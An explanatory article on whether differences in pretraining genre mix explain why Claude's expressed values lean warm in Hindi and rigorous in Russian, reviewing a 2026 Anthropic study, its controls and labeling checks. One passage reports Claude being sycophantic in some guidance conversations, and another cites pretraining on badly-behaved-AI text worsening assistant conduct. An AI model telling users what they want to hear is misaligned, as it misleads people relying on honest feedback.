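# How the genre mix of pretraining text may shape a language model's style and values across languages

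## Pretraining data, genre, style and expressed values

Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude answer in dozens of languages, and the character of their answers can change with the language. *Claude's values across models and languages*, a July 2026 study by Anthropic, found that Claude leaned toward warmth in Hindi and toward rigor in Russian. The study gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian. The Hindi reply might dwell on what is promising in the plan, and the Russian reply on the thin evidence behind the sales forecast. Both replies could be accurate, but the two people would come away with different ideas of how good the plan is.

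Anthropic does not yet know why the values a model expresses differ across languages. One hypothesis is that professional writing makes up a larger share of the training text in some languages, and that a model learning a language from that text picks up its style and values. Professional writing is text people write for work, such as research articles, contracts, technical documentation and business reports. Anthropic raised this idea briefly, as one of several possibilities.

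### How a model picks up a manner of writing

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word; a model might handle "unsuccessful" as "un", "success" and "ful". In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text, called a corpus, and keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum

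$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The sum is small when the model gives high probability to the text as people wrote it.

Pretraining corpora are very large. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared open models pretrained on 12 to 36 trillion tokens each. Much pretraining text comes from the web. Programs called crawlers copy pages in bulk, and a quality filter (a rule or a classifier) selects which pages enter the corpus.

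The model learns politeness and formality because they help it predict text, though the training procedure doesn't explicitly target either. After "We regret to inform", the next token is almost certainly "you", and the rest of the letter is unlikely to contain slang. A model that ignored such cues would predict badly, so training favors one that continues a text in the style of its opening.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because web pages often list questions. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with examples of good answers, then use comparisons between better and worse ones. Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to give the model its intended values and conduct. On its research web page *Alignment*, Anthropic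 describes this as training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and adds that it also works on an ideal persona for the assistant.

Post-training can also change a model's writing style. Nieth and colleagues had seven post-trained models write five kinds of English text, from conversations to news reports, and counted 67 grammatical features in the output. In all five kinds, every model's texts differed more from human texts than two samples of human texts differed from each other. The researchers suspect that post-training is partly responsible, citing an experiment by Reinhart and colleagues in which the base version of Llama, Meta's open model, wrote much more like people than the post-trained version did. Pretraining and post-training both shape the Hindi and Russian replies about the business plan, so a trait of those replies is weak evidence about the pretraining text.

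### What a genre is

The linguist Douglas Biber has spent decades measuring how grammar varies between kinds of text. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language used in a particular situation, which includes the purpose of the communication. To analyze a register, they describe the situation, find the words and structures that are common in it, and explain those structures by what people are trying to do. Friends talking face to face use "I" and "you" constantly and ask many questions because they are addressing each other. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and has little reason to mention private feelings, so these features are rare in news, though seldom absent. Conversation and news both contain nouns and pronouns, but in very different proportions.

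"Register" is the linguists' term. The more familiar word is "genre", and from here on genre means what Biber and Conrad call register: a kind of text, such as a news report, a forum thread or a manual, that owes its identity to its situation and purpose. (Biber and Conrad themselves keep "genre" for something narrower, the conventional layout of a whole text, such as the way a letter opens and closes.)

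A short invented case shows the differences. Someone has applied for a job in a laboratory and has not got it. The official letter goes:

> Following careful consideration, the selection committee regrets to inform you that your application for the position of laboratory assistant has been unsuccessful. A large number of applications was received.

A friend who works there sends a note:

> Hey, I'm really sorry, but you didn't get the lab job. I think it's just because loads of people applied.

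The news is much the same. The grammar is not:

| Feature | Official letter (29 words) | Friend's note (20 words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractions | 0 | 3 |
| First-person pronouns | 0 | 2 |
| Second-person pronouns, including "your" | 2 | 1 |
| Nouns | 9 | 4 |
| Nouns ending in "-tion" | 5 | 0 |
| Adjectives placed before a noun | 2 | 0 |
| Passive verbs with no agent | 1 | 0 |
| "That" left out after a verb | 0 | 1 |

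All of these are among the 67 features that Biber listed in 1988 and that Nieth and colleagues reused. Biber found that the features vary together in groups. Texts with many contractions also tend to have many first- and second-person pronouns, verbs like "think" and omissions of "that", and they tend to have fewer nouns, shorter words and fewer prepositions. Two letters are too few to establish this pattern, and the official one even has more second-person pronouns than the friend's note, but the pattern is strong over millions of words. *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) reports about 2,000 passive verbs per million words of conversation and about 18,000 per million words of academic writing. Adjectives before nouns are more than three times as common in academic research writing. Of the 133 four-word sequences that occur more than 20 times per million words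 in conversation, only four are that common in academic prose.

Biber concludes from this that an average over a mixed corpus describes none of the genres in it, which matters for any comparison between languages. If the Russian part of a corpus has more nouns per sentence than the Hindi part, the cause might be Russian grammar, or the Russian part might contain more reports and fewer chats.

Sorting web pages by genre takes some judgment. Annotators who follow the *Web register annotation guidelines* from TurkuNLP, a Finnish research group, classify a page by its purpose, which may be to narrate events, give instructions, convey information, express an opinion, or describe facts in order to persuade or sell. The guidelines divide these purposes into finer labels such as news report, recipe, research article, legal terms and review. They have no separate label for professional writing. Research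 articles and legal terms clearly belong to it, as do many sales pages and editorials, so anyone who claims that one language has more professional writing than another must first say which labels count.

Genre is easy to confuse with three other properties of a text.

- Topic is what a text is about. A surgeon's research article and a patient's forum post can both be about the same knee operation.
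- Dialect depends on who is writing. A British car manual says "boot" where an American one says "trunk", and both are manuals.
- Culture is the hardest to keep apart. Cultural content means the norms and beliefs of a language community that appear in its texts whatever their genre. If a community holds that the young should defer to the old, that norm can surface in a novel, an advice column and an office memo alike.

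Register is harder to separate from culture in practice than by definition. Gracheva (2023) describes registers as "culturally-recognized" varieties and stresses how much texts within one register differ. A community partly decides what counts as an official letter, and perhaps how apologetic it should sound.

### Style and expressed values

Style is how something is said with the content held fixed, including its formality, hedging, length and politeness. An official letter and a friend's note differ mostly in style. Researchers can measure shifts in style by counting features such as parts of speech. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people revised themselves with essays that three language models rewrote. The human revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and raised adjectives by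 57 to 90%, which moved the essays toward the style of an official letter. Even when asked to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. These figures describe finished models, so they don't show which stage of training produced the shift.

An expressed value is a consideration that visibly guides a reply, such as accuracy or encouragement. The idea comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the normative considerations that appear to influence a model's answers to subjective questions. In one example, a user complains that a job does not suit them. A reply that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", and one that suggests using the job to learn new skills expresses "professional growth". Huang and colleagues identify these values from the text of the reply and make no claim about the model's inner values.

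Values can change while style stays the same. If the friend had added "you'll walk the next one", the message would have put encouragement first. If the friend had instead written "your cover letter never mentioned the training they'd asked for", the message would have been just as casual but put accuracy first. The committee could make either point in official prose. In real replies, style and values are sometimes harder to separate, since a hedge may be a habit of phrasing or a sign of care about the facts.

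Replies that express more of some values tend to express less of others. For example, replies with a lot of encouragement usually correct fewer details, although a single reply can do both. A value axis is a scale between two such groups of values, such as warmth and rigor. Claude's Hindi and Russian replies differ on the warmth-to-rigor axis.

The genre hypothesis therefore makes two claims. The first is that a model trained on more contracts and reports will write more like them, which is fairly easy to believe. The second goes further, claiming that the model's behavior will also favor accuracy over encouragement. Evidence about nouns and passives does not establish the second claim.

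### Which variety of a language a model learns

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) argue in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* that a language model represents a particular variety of a language such as Hindi or Russian, rather than the language as a whole. They define a variety as a population of texts distinguished by who produced them (dialect), in what circumstances (register) and when (period). Every corpus is a sample of some variety, whether or not its compilers know which one, and the model learns that variety. The "Russian" in a pretraining corpus is therefore the Russian of the pages that a crawler reached and a quality filter kept, which may be a poor sample of what Russian speakers say and write.

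The genre mix of a language's training text is the share of the text that each genre makes up. Both the choice of genres and their shares matter. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, imagines an English corpus of 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news and 20% social media posts, and notes that other ratios would give a different corpus, so the model would be learning something different.

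A little probability shows when the mix should make a difference. Take an idealized model that matches its corpus perfectly. Faced with an opening, it weighs each genre $g$ by

$$p(g \mid \text{opening}) \propto \pi_g \, p(\text{opening} \mid g),$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of the genre in the corpus and the other factor is how common the opening is within that genre. Compare Trott's corpus with one that has 20% Wikipedia, 20% news and 60% social media. If an opening is equally common in all three genres, the model trained on Trott's corpus continues it as a social media post 20% of the time, and the other model does so 60% of the time. Now take an opening that is 50 times as common in social media posts as in the other two genres. The figures become about 93% and 99%, and the mix hardly matters. So the genre mix should show most where a request leaves the manner of the answer open. A request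 for feedback on a business plan is arguably of that sort. But post-training teaches a model what an assistant's answer looks like, and this may settle the question before the corpus shares have much say.

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024, preprint) is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it gives weaker support to the idea that genre mix shapes a model's values than to the idea that it shapes style. Grieve and colleagues say that a society's values and expectations are present in its patterns of language use. They attribute much of misalignment to "varietal misalignment", a mismatch between the language varieties in the corpus and those the model is supposed to serve. But they tie values mainly to dialect, meaning which social groups wrote the text, while balancing registers is supposed to help a model perform adequately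 across different contexts. They do not go as far as claiming that a genre brings values of its own.

There are four possible explanations for the difference between the two replies about the business plan. The first is genre mix, with more reports and manuals in the Russian training text and more personal or conversational writing in the Hindi. The second is culture, if Hindi and Russian texts of every genre carry different norms about how to give criticism. The third is language-specific alignment, which means that Claude received more alignment training in one language or that the training worked better there. The fourth is a difference in the users or the measurement. Hindi speakers may ask in a different tone, and the human or automated graders may judge warmth in Hindi and Russian by different standards.

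## What was observed: Claude's expressed values in twenty languages

The contrast between Hindi and Russian comes from a single study, which Anthropic published on 13 July 2026. The researchers took real conversations in twenty languages, measured the values Claude expressed in each, and tried to correct statistically for differences in what people had asked. The result therefore depends on how accurate the measurement and the correction are. The business plan in the contrast is a hypothetical example, and the researchers did not send Claude one plan in two languages and compare the replies.

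### From conversations to four axes

The list of values came from an earlier study, *Values in the Wild*. Huang and colleagues took 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and used a language model to discard those in which the replies rested mainly on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read the remaining 308,210 and gave each value it found in the replies a short name, such as "intellectual curiosity". The resulting list of 3,307 names was impractical for comparing twenty languages because most of the values were so rare. Three quarters of them each turned up less than 0.04% of the time, while helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness together made up almost 24% of all occurrences.

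For the 2026 study, the researchers sorted the 3,307 values by hand into 339 groups with similar meanings. They then drew 309,815 new conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task. They took equal numbers from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the twenty most common languages on Claude.ai, or about 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language. The conversations date from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news article *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

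Equal sampling keeps differences in which model people use from looking like differences between languages. Sonnet 4.6 is the default free model and Opus 4.7 is a paid one, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (2026). Sonnet 4.6 is also the warmest of the three models. If most speakers of some language used the free version, a plain random sample would make Claude look warmer in that language even if each model behaved the same way in every language.

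Next, a Claude model (Sonnet 4.6, according to The Decoder) went through each conversation and marked every one of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. Each conversation thereby became a row of 339 ones and zeros. Anthropic compressed these rows with dimensionality reduction, a family of techniques that find which values tend to occur together and replace them with a few scales. One scale from warmth to rigor can thus stand in for encouragement, positive framing and accuracy without losing much. In the simplest techniques of this kind, the position of conversation $i$ on an axis is a weighted sum,

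$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{339} w_j \, v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if value $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weight $w_j$ is positive for values at one end of the axis and negative for values at the other.

On a toy axis where each warm value has weight 1 and each rigorous value has weight −1, a reply with encouragement, positive framing and accuracy scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A reply with only encouragement also scores 1. A language can therefore lean toward warmth because its replies contain more encouragement or because they contain less correction. The difference matters to the person with the business plan, because only less correction would hide a problem with the sales forecast.

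Anthropic's analysis produced four axes. The table lists some of the most heavily weighted values at each end of each axis, and the languages in which Claude leaned furthest toward that end.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Furthest toward the first end | Furthest toward the second end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
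| Candor vs. execution | Intellectual honesty, humility | Results orientation, optimization | Dutch | Indonesian |
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |

Languages differed most on the first two axes in the table and least on the last two. In Hindi and Arabic, the warmth consisted of polite language, humor, playfulness and praise for the person's ideas and work. In English and Russian, Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Dutch, Claude's candor consisted of admitting its errors.

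English and Arabic are at or near opposite ends of three axes. These may reflect one broad contrast between the two languages rather than three separate findings. The axes also share some values, with transparency counting toward both rigor and candor, and accommodation toward both deference and brevity.

Anthropic measured each language's position, like each model's, as a distance from the mean of all conversations in the sample. "Warm in Hindi" therefore means warmer than the average of these twenty languages, and Claude might still be fairly rigorous in Hindi by another standard.

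The candor and execution results need more careful interpretation than the warmth results. The Decoder reports that warmth traded off against rigor, and deference against caution, but that candor and execution could appear together in one conversation, as could depth and brevity. Claude's lean toward execution in Indonesian may therefore not mean that it is less candid in that language.

### How large the differences are

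Anthropic states the models' differences in standard deviations (σ), which measure how widely individual conversations scatter around the mean. Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward warmth by 0.17σ and toward deference and brevity by 0.14σ each. Opus 4.6 leaned toward rigor by 0.10σ, deference by 0.09σ and brevity by 0.08σ. Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution rather than deference by 0.24σ, and toward depth rather than brevity by 0.23σ.

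The largest gap between models is 0.38σ, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution. If conversations roughly follow a bell curve along that axis, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% means no difference. Averaging the squares of the three models' positions gives 0.028, so the choice of model accounts for about 3% of the variation along the axis. Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation across conversations.

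Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 leans the most toward rigor, but this doesn't fit these numbers. The three models contributed equal numbers of conversations, so their average positions on an axis should sum to zero, as they do on deference and brevity to within rounding. Since Sonnet 4.6 is at 0.17σ toward warmth and Opus 4.6 is at 0.10σ toward rigor, Opus 4.7 should be at about 0.07σ toward rigor, behind Opus 4.6. The difference between the two Opus models is only about 0.03σ, but the effects being compared are also small.

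Anthropic's article ranks and plots the languages' profiles, but its text doesn't give the size of the differences in standard deviations. The ranking doesn't show whether the differences are large, because even tiny ones are detectable in a sample this big. Each language has about 15,500 conversations. If they are independent, the random error in a language's average position is about $1/\sqrt{15{,}500} \approx 0.008$σ, so a gap of 0.03σ between two languages would be clearly distinguishable from chance, though a user would never notice it. Anthropic says that Claude's values "vary meaningfully" with language, which suggests larger differences, but it doesn't say how large.

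According to The Decoder, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values that remained after Anthropic controlled for task, topic and user values. Some of the variation in the 339 value labels is predictable from the kind of conversation. For example, Huang and colleagues had found that "healthy boundaries" appears disproportionately in relationship advice. Anthropic removed this predictable variation before calculating the 15%.

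The four axes capture 15% of the variation in the 339 values. If the values varied equally and independently, any four axes would capture 4/339, or about 1.2%, so these axes do pick up real regularities. The other 85% contains everything else that distinguishes one reply from another, along with errors in the labels. Two languages could therefore have identical profiles on the four axes and still differ in, say, how often Claude appeals to family or tradition. The 15% also includes variation from all sources, not just language. Most of the spread along an axis is between conversations in the same language with the same model, as the 3% figure for models suggests.

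### The causes Anthropic proposes

Anthropic briefly offers its explanations near the end of the language results, starting with two ways the training data is uneven across languages.

The first imbalance is in quantity. Some languages have far more data than others, and training Claude to express consistent values may work better where data is abundant. The second is in composition. "Some languages might be overrepresented in professional writing", which may reflect different values. Anthropic adds that the two imbalances could act together.

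Anthropic raises a third possible explanation when it asks how much of the variation is desirable. Languages carry different conversational norms, and Claude may be responding to them. Anthropic also says that Claude may match its intended behavior more closely in some languages than in others. That would be a gap in training and would leave some language communities worse served.

The remark about professional writing is loosely worded. Taken literally, it is about the share of a language within professional writing, while the genre hypothesis is about the share of professional writing within a language. The two come to the same thing if "overrepresented" means relative to the language's share of the whole corpus, because by the rules of probability

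$$\frac{p(\text{language} \mid \text{professional})}{p(\text{language})} = \frac{p(\text{professional} \mid \text{language})}{p(\text{professional})}.$$

If Russian made up 6% of a corpus but 9% of the professional writing in it, professional writing would be one and a half times as common in the Russian part as in the corpus overall. But if "overrepresented" means relative to the number of speakers, a language could be overrepresented in professional writing without that writing being a larger share of its text. English, for example, might supply most of the world's professional writing simply because it supplies most of the text of every kind. Anthropic doesn't say which meaning it intends, which languages it has in mind, or whether professional writing would push Claude toward rigor. It also refers to "training data" in general, which includes post-training data.

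Anthropic tested none of these candidate explanations. The study did not measure the genres in the training text, compare models trained on different mixes, or report results from a base model. Some press coverage was less careful. The Week wrote as if Anthropic had stated the overrepresentation in professional writing as fact and had actually seen the hypothetical business plan.

### Could the users explain it?

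Claude may have the same dispositions in every language and still produce different averages if people bring it different problems. All the causes proposed above rest on the assumption that Claude itself behaves differently in different languages.

Figures from another Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, show how strong this effect can be. The programmer Simon Willison quotes them on his weblog: Claude was sycophantic (it told people what they wanted to hear) in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If, in each of two languages, Claude were sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations and a hypothetical 5% of all others, and relationships made up 40% of conversations in one language and 10% in the other, the overall rates would be 13% and 7%. Claude would look almost twice as sycophantic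 in the first language, even though it behaved the same way in both.

Something like this could easily happen in Hindi. A bilingual engineer in Delhi might use English to ask about a contract and Hindi to ask about a quarrel with a brother. The Hindi sample would then contain more family quarrels, and most people would want a warm reply to those.

Anthropic's statistical controls are meant to address this problem. In effect, they compare the same kind of request across languages, such as relationship advice in Hindi and in Russian, among users who express similar values. The toy gap between 13% and 7% would disappear under such a comparison. The commentator hilaryan (2026) concludes in *One Model, Many Personalities* that the results "cannot be explained away by people in different languages simply asking different things".

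The controls remove differences only to the extent that the labels record them, and the labels Anthropic lists omit several things that should affect a reply, such as the quality of the user's work. Two requests can share the task "give feedback" and the topic "business plan" even though one contains a finished plan with a spreadsheet and the other an idea from the night before. Claude should examine the finished plan closely, while the new idea may call for some encouragement. If Russian speakers submit finished plans more often, Claude will look more rigorous in Russian because it is responding appropriately to their work.

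Users' tone may also explain some of the differences between languages. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 typically mirrors the user's tone and formality. If it does this in every language, it will write more warmly in languages whose users write more warmly. The control for user values accounts for some of this effect, but a person can be friendly without expressing any value that a labeler would record. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues counted only the values that users stated outright and found none in 54.9% of conversations. The 2026 labels may capture more, but Anthropic lists age, profession, region, and subtle differences in tone and style among the factors that may shape Claude's values and remain to be studied.

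The controls can also remove too much. A user whom Claude has just encouraged may become more enthusiastic in the next message, and controlling for that enthusiasm removes part of Claude's own effect. The true differences between languages could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured ones.

A cleaner way to rule out differences between users is to write the prompts oneself and translate them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, reports such a test on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The author asked about sensitive topics in four languages and compared how favorably each model scored them. The scores still differed by language, which differences between users can't explain because the test had no users. But the author cautions that the topics were few, and the magazine The Argument found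 that models mostly give the same answers to fixed survey questions in every language. Both tests also measure opinions rather than tone. A model could give the same opinion of a business plan in Hindi and Russian but much more gently in one of them, or give different opinions equally gently. The LessWrong result makes it less likely that differences between users explain everything, but it doesn't show how much of the warmth in Hindi they explain.

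### Could the labels explain it?

The remaining possibility is that Claude's replies are equally warm in every language but the labeler, Sonnet 4.6, labels them differently. It made 339 judgments per conversation about whether a value was present, and its threshold may not have been the same in Hindi as in Russian.

Politeness seems most likely to cause labeling errors. Courteous Hindi speakers often add the particle "ji" to a name or to the word for "yes" as a mark of respect, which is frequently little more than good manners. A labeler that counted every "ji" as warmth would find a lot of warmth in Hindi. Anthropic lists polite language among the behaviors behind the warmth in Hindi and Arabic, so part of the measured difference in values may reflect style or the ordinary conventions of the language.

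Having a Claude model judge Claude is also somewhat circular, a risk Anthropic had acknowledged for the 2025 method, according to AI News' *How does AI judge?*. The resulting bias could make differences between languages look larger or smaller than they are. For example, if Sonnet 4.6 has learned that effusive encouragement is normal in Hindi, it may write more of it and also fail to label it, which would make the measured gap too small.

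According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked the labels by having people review some of them by hand and by translating 800 conversations into eight languages to test for bias. A conversation and its translation have the same content, so if the labeler rates the Hindi version as warmer, the difference comes from the labeler or the translation rather than from Claude's behavior. After these checks, Anthropic did not rule out some remaining bias.

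Its caution makes sense because the test covered only eight of the twenty languages and used translated replies, which are not what Claude would have written in those languages. A Hindi translation of an English reply may well lack the "ji" that Claude would have used when writing in Hindi from the start. The labeler could then pass the test on translations and still misread the original Hindi conversations. *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual benchmarks for machine translation emphasize accurate words and grammar, and often overlook whether a text works for readers in the culture it is meant for. If the test's translations came from a machine, they could be correct sentence by sentence and still lose the cues that matter most here.

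Anthropic also finds it somewhat reassuring that its profiles of the three models match their reputations, with Sonnet 4.6 known for warmth and Opus 4.7 for hedging. The Decoder objects that this is not an independent check, because some of those impressions come from Anthropic itself. Even if it were, the match would support only the comparison between models, not the one between languages. A labeler could rank three models correctly within every language and still apply a lower threshold for warmth in Hindi than in Russian.

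Biased labels could account for much of the warmth in Hindi and Arabic, but probably not for the rigor at the other end of the axis. Whether a phrase is warm or merely polite depends on the language, and a labeler could plausibly mistake politeness for warmth thousands of times. It is much easier to tell, in any language, whether a reply asks for evidence or corrects a figure, which are the behaviors Anthropic reports for Russian and English.

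## The case for genre mix as the cause

Suppose the labels are right and differences between users don't explain the gap, so that Claude really does write more warmly in Hindi than in Russian. In its strongest form, the genre hypothesis explains this with a chain of three premises:

1. Languages differ in genre mix. Professional writing makes up a larger share of the Russian training text than of the Hindi.
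2. Genres differ in values as well as style. Reports and manuals put accuracy first more often than personal messages and advice columns do.
3. The difference survives post-training. A model that leans toward professional writing in Russian after pretraining still does so as an assistant.

The evidence on each premise comes later. The explanation requires all three premises to be true, so it is less probable than any one of them. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be only about 34%. But if the premises hold, they would produce the gap through a fairly simple mechanism.

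### Inferring the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that predicting text well requires some representation of who probably wrote it. An author's beliefs and goals affect what comes next, so a model that can estimate them from the start of a text will predict the rest better.

Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles and used it to generate new ones, of which 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with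 98% accuracy.

So the network imitated one kind of author throughout each article, and each kind's share of the articles roughly matched its share of the encyclopedia. The genre hypothesis holds only if language models imitate consultants and friends in the same way.

Cues about the author can also affect how accurate a model is. Andreas discusses a test by Lin and colleagues made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained any information about the questions. This seems to support the second premise only in part, because the first prompt also described the professor's wish to answer truthfully. A contract or a manual rarely describes its author's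 wishes, so a model would have to infer them from how the text is written.

### How the mix enters a reply

If a model is uncertain about the genre, its reply is in effect a draw from a mixture of genres. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, write a model's output as a sum over hidden "concepts", properties that stay fixed throughout a document. With genre as the concept, the probability of a reply $r$ to a prompt $x$ in language $L$ is

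$$p(r \mid x, L) = \sum_g p(g \mid x, L)\; p(r \mid g, x, L).$$

The first factor is the probability of genre $g$ given the prompt and the language, which is the weight used in the example of Trott's corpora. Genre mix affects the reply through this factor. The second factor is the probability of the reply within that genre. Culture mainly affects this one, since a Hindi advice column may be warmer than a Russian one.

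Here is an invented example with two genres. Warm wording appears in 20% of professional continuations and 70% of personal ones, in both languages, so culture plays no part. The training text of language A is 80% professional and that of language B is 40% professional. With no context, the share of warm continuations is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 30\%$$

in language A and

$$0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 50\%$$

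in language B.

If a prompt is 9 times more likely to appear in personal text than in professional text, personal writing in language A gets a weight of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 against 0.8 for professional writing, which makes it about 69% probable. The warm share rises to about 55% in language A and about 67% in language B. The table also includes a prompt that favors personal writing even more strongly and one that favors professional writing.

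| Prompt | Personal genre, A | Personal genre, B | Warm, A | Warm, B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 times likelier in professional text | 3% | 14% | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
| No context | 20% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 9 times likelier in personal text | 69% | 93% | 55% | 67% | 12 points |
| 99 times likelier in personal text | 96% | 99% | 68% | 70% | 2 points |

The odds of personal writing are six times as high in language B in every row, but this difference hardly changes the reply once personal writing is nearly certain in both languages. As with Trott's corpora, the genre mix matters most where the context leaves the genre unclear. Even a request for feedback on a business plan may have a clear genre if it comes with a spreadsheet and a loan application.

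The effect should also fade as context accumulates. In the idealized setting that Xie and colleagues analyze, the weight on a wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, provided the concepts are distinct enough. But a small initial difference might persist in a long conversation, because the model's own words become part of the context. If a Russian reply opens like a report, it is more likely to continue like one, and the next reply may do the same.

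Older base models provide some evidence of this mechanism. *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (Ersoy, Vizcarra and colleagues, 2023) tested two of them, XGLM and BLOOM, in five languages. The researchers gave the models neutral openings of one to three words, and a native or proficient speaker of each language judged whether the continuations were formal. Every coherent Arabic continuation from the larger BLOOM model was formal. In Spanish, the share of formal continuations was 67 percentage points higher than the share of informal ones, while in English it was 13 points lower.

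Ersoy and colleagues attribute the Arabic result to the training text. Most of BLOOM's Arabic came from a collection dominated by Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Context only partly overcame the influence of that text. After a longer informal prompt, BLOOM stayed informal 94% of the time in English but only 51% in Arabic, as the formula predicts when one genre dominates the corpus.

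The comparison between the five languages is rough because formality meant something different in each. In Arabic, for example, a single dialect word made a text informal. Comparing the two models within Arabic avoids this problem. The larger XGLM model, trained on a different corpus, stayed informal after 77% of informal Arabic prompts, compared with 51% for BLOOM. The models differ in other ways too, but Arabic grammar and Arab culture can't explain the gap, since both models were writing Arabic.

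### What post-training leaves of it

Claude is not a base model, so the third premise has to carry the effect through post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea of author inference to assistants. According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, meaning the kinds of character who might be speaking. Each post-training example then adds weight to the personas that would have given that answer and takes weight from the others. Read literally, this is Bayes' rule:

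$$p(\text{persona} \mid \text{training}) \propto p(\text{persona}) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{persona}),$$

where $y_i$ is the answer to input $x_i$ in the training data. The result is still a distribution, which the conversation narrows further. If Russian training text contains more exacting consultants and Hindi training text more encouraging mentors, the two assistants could start from different distributions and remain somewhat different.

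By the same formula, post-training could easily erase the difference. If each example were just 1% more likely to come from a warm persona than from a rigorous one, about 460 examples would shift the odds 99-fold, as much as the prompt in the last row of the table. Developers train on far more examples than that. On this reading, the genre mix still has an effect only where post-training barely distinguishes the two manners, or in languages where it has few examples.

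Marks and colleagues think the literal reading is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues showing that the composition of pretraining text can affect an assistant's behavior after post-training. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. But those descriptions were about AI, whereas a tax manual has no obvious bearing on how an AI should give feedback.

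Marks and colleagues also report a finding by Lu and colleagues, who located the assistant persona inside several models and found that it lies close to helpful, professional human characters. If post-training selects a helpful professional in every language, the remaining differences between languages would come from how each language's texts portray such a person. Those differences would be within a genre, which fits the cultural explanation better than the genre hypothesis.

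Finished models have some of the style of formal writing. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted English expressions of obligation, such as "must", "should" and "have to", in stories that people and models wrote from the same 150 prompts. People used 25.7 per 10,000 words, compared with 7.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 9.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' rates were within or below the range of books published over the past century. Hart and colleagues attribute the models' lower rates to the formal writing in their training data.

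Their further test only partly supports that account. If models had absorbed the norms of books, their shortfall relative to people should be smallest for expressions that have become more common in books. There was a weak correlation in that direction among negative expressions such as "cannot" (0.26), but the correlation was in the opposite direction among positive ones such as "have to" (−0.31). These correlations are based on only nine and seven expressions, respectively, so neither is much evidence.

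The larger problem is that Hart and colleagues compared people with post-trained models, so the formal style may come from post-training rather than pretraining. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes collections of model-written English and Czech, reports that base models generally match the styles of human genres better than post-trained models do. Post-training evidently changes some of what a model learned about genre, and those changes might differ between languages, which is the subject of the alignment explanation.

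### When a language has too little of one manner

The example with languages A and B assumed that the model had learned both genres equally well in both languages. But a language may have so little personal or advisory text that the model learns that style poorly. The model may then fall back on professional writing in the same language, or on English.

A simple weighted average shows how this would work. Let $w$ be the share of warm wording in a language's personal writing and $n$ the amount of such writing in the corpus. Let $w_0$ be the warm share in the text the model falls back on, and $m$ the weight of that fallback. The model's estimate is then

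$$\hat{w} = \frac{n\,w + m\,w_0}{n + m}.$$

With $w$ at 70% and a professional fallback at 20%, the estimate is 65% when $n$ is nine times $m$, and 45% when $n$ equals $m$. A clearer prompt doesn't help, because the model could identify a request for personal advice with certainty and still answer too stiffly.

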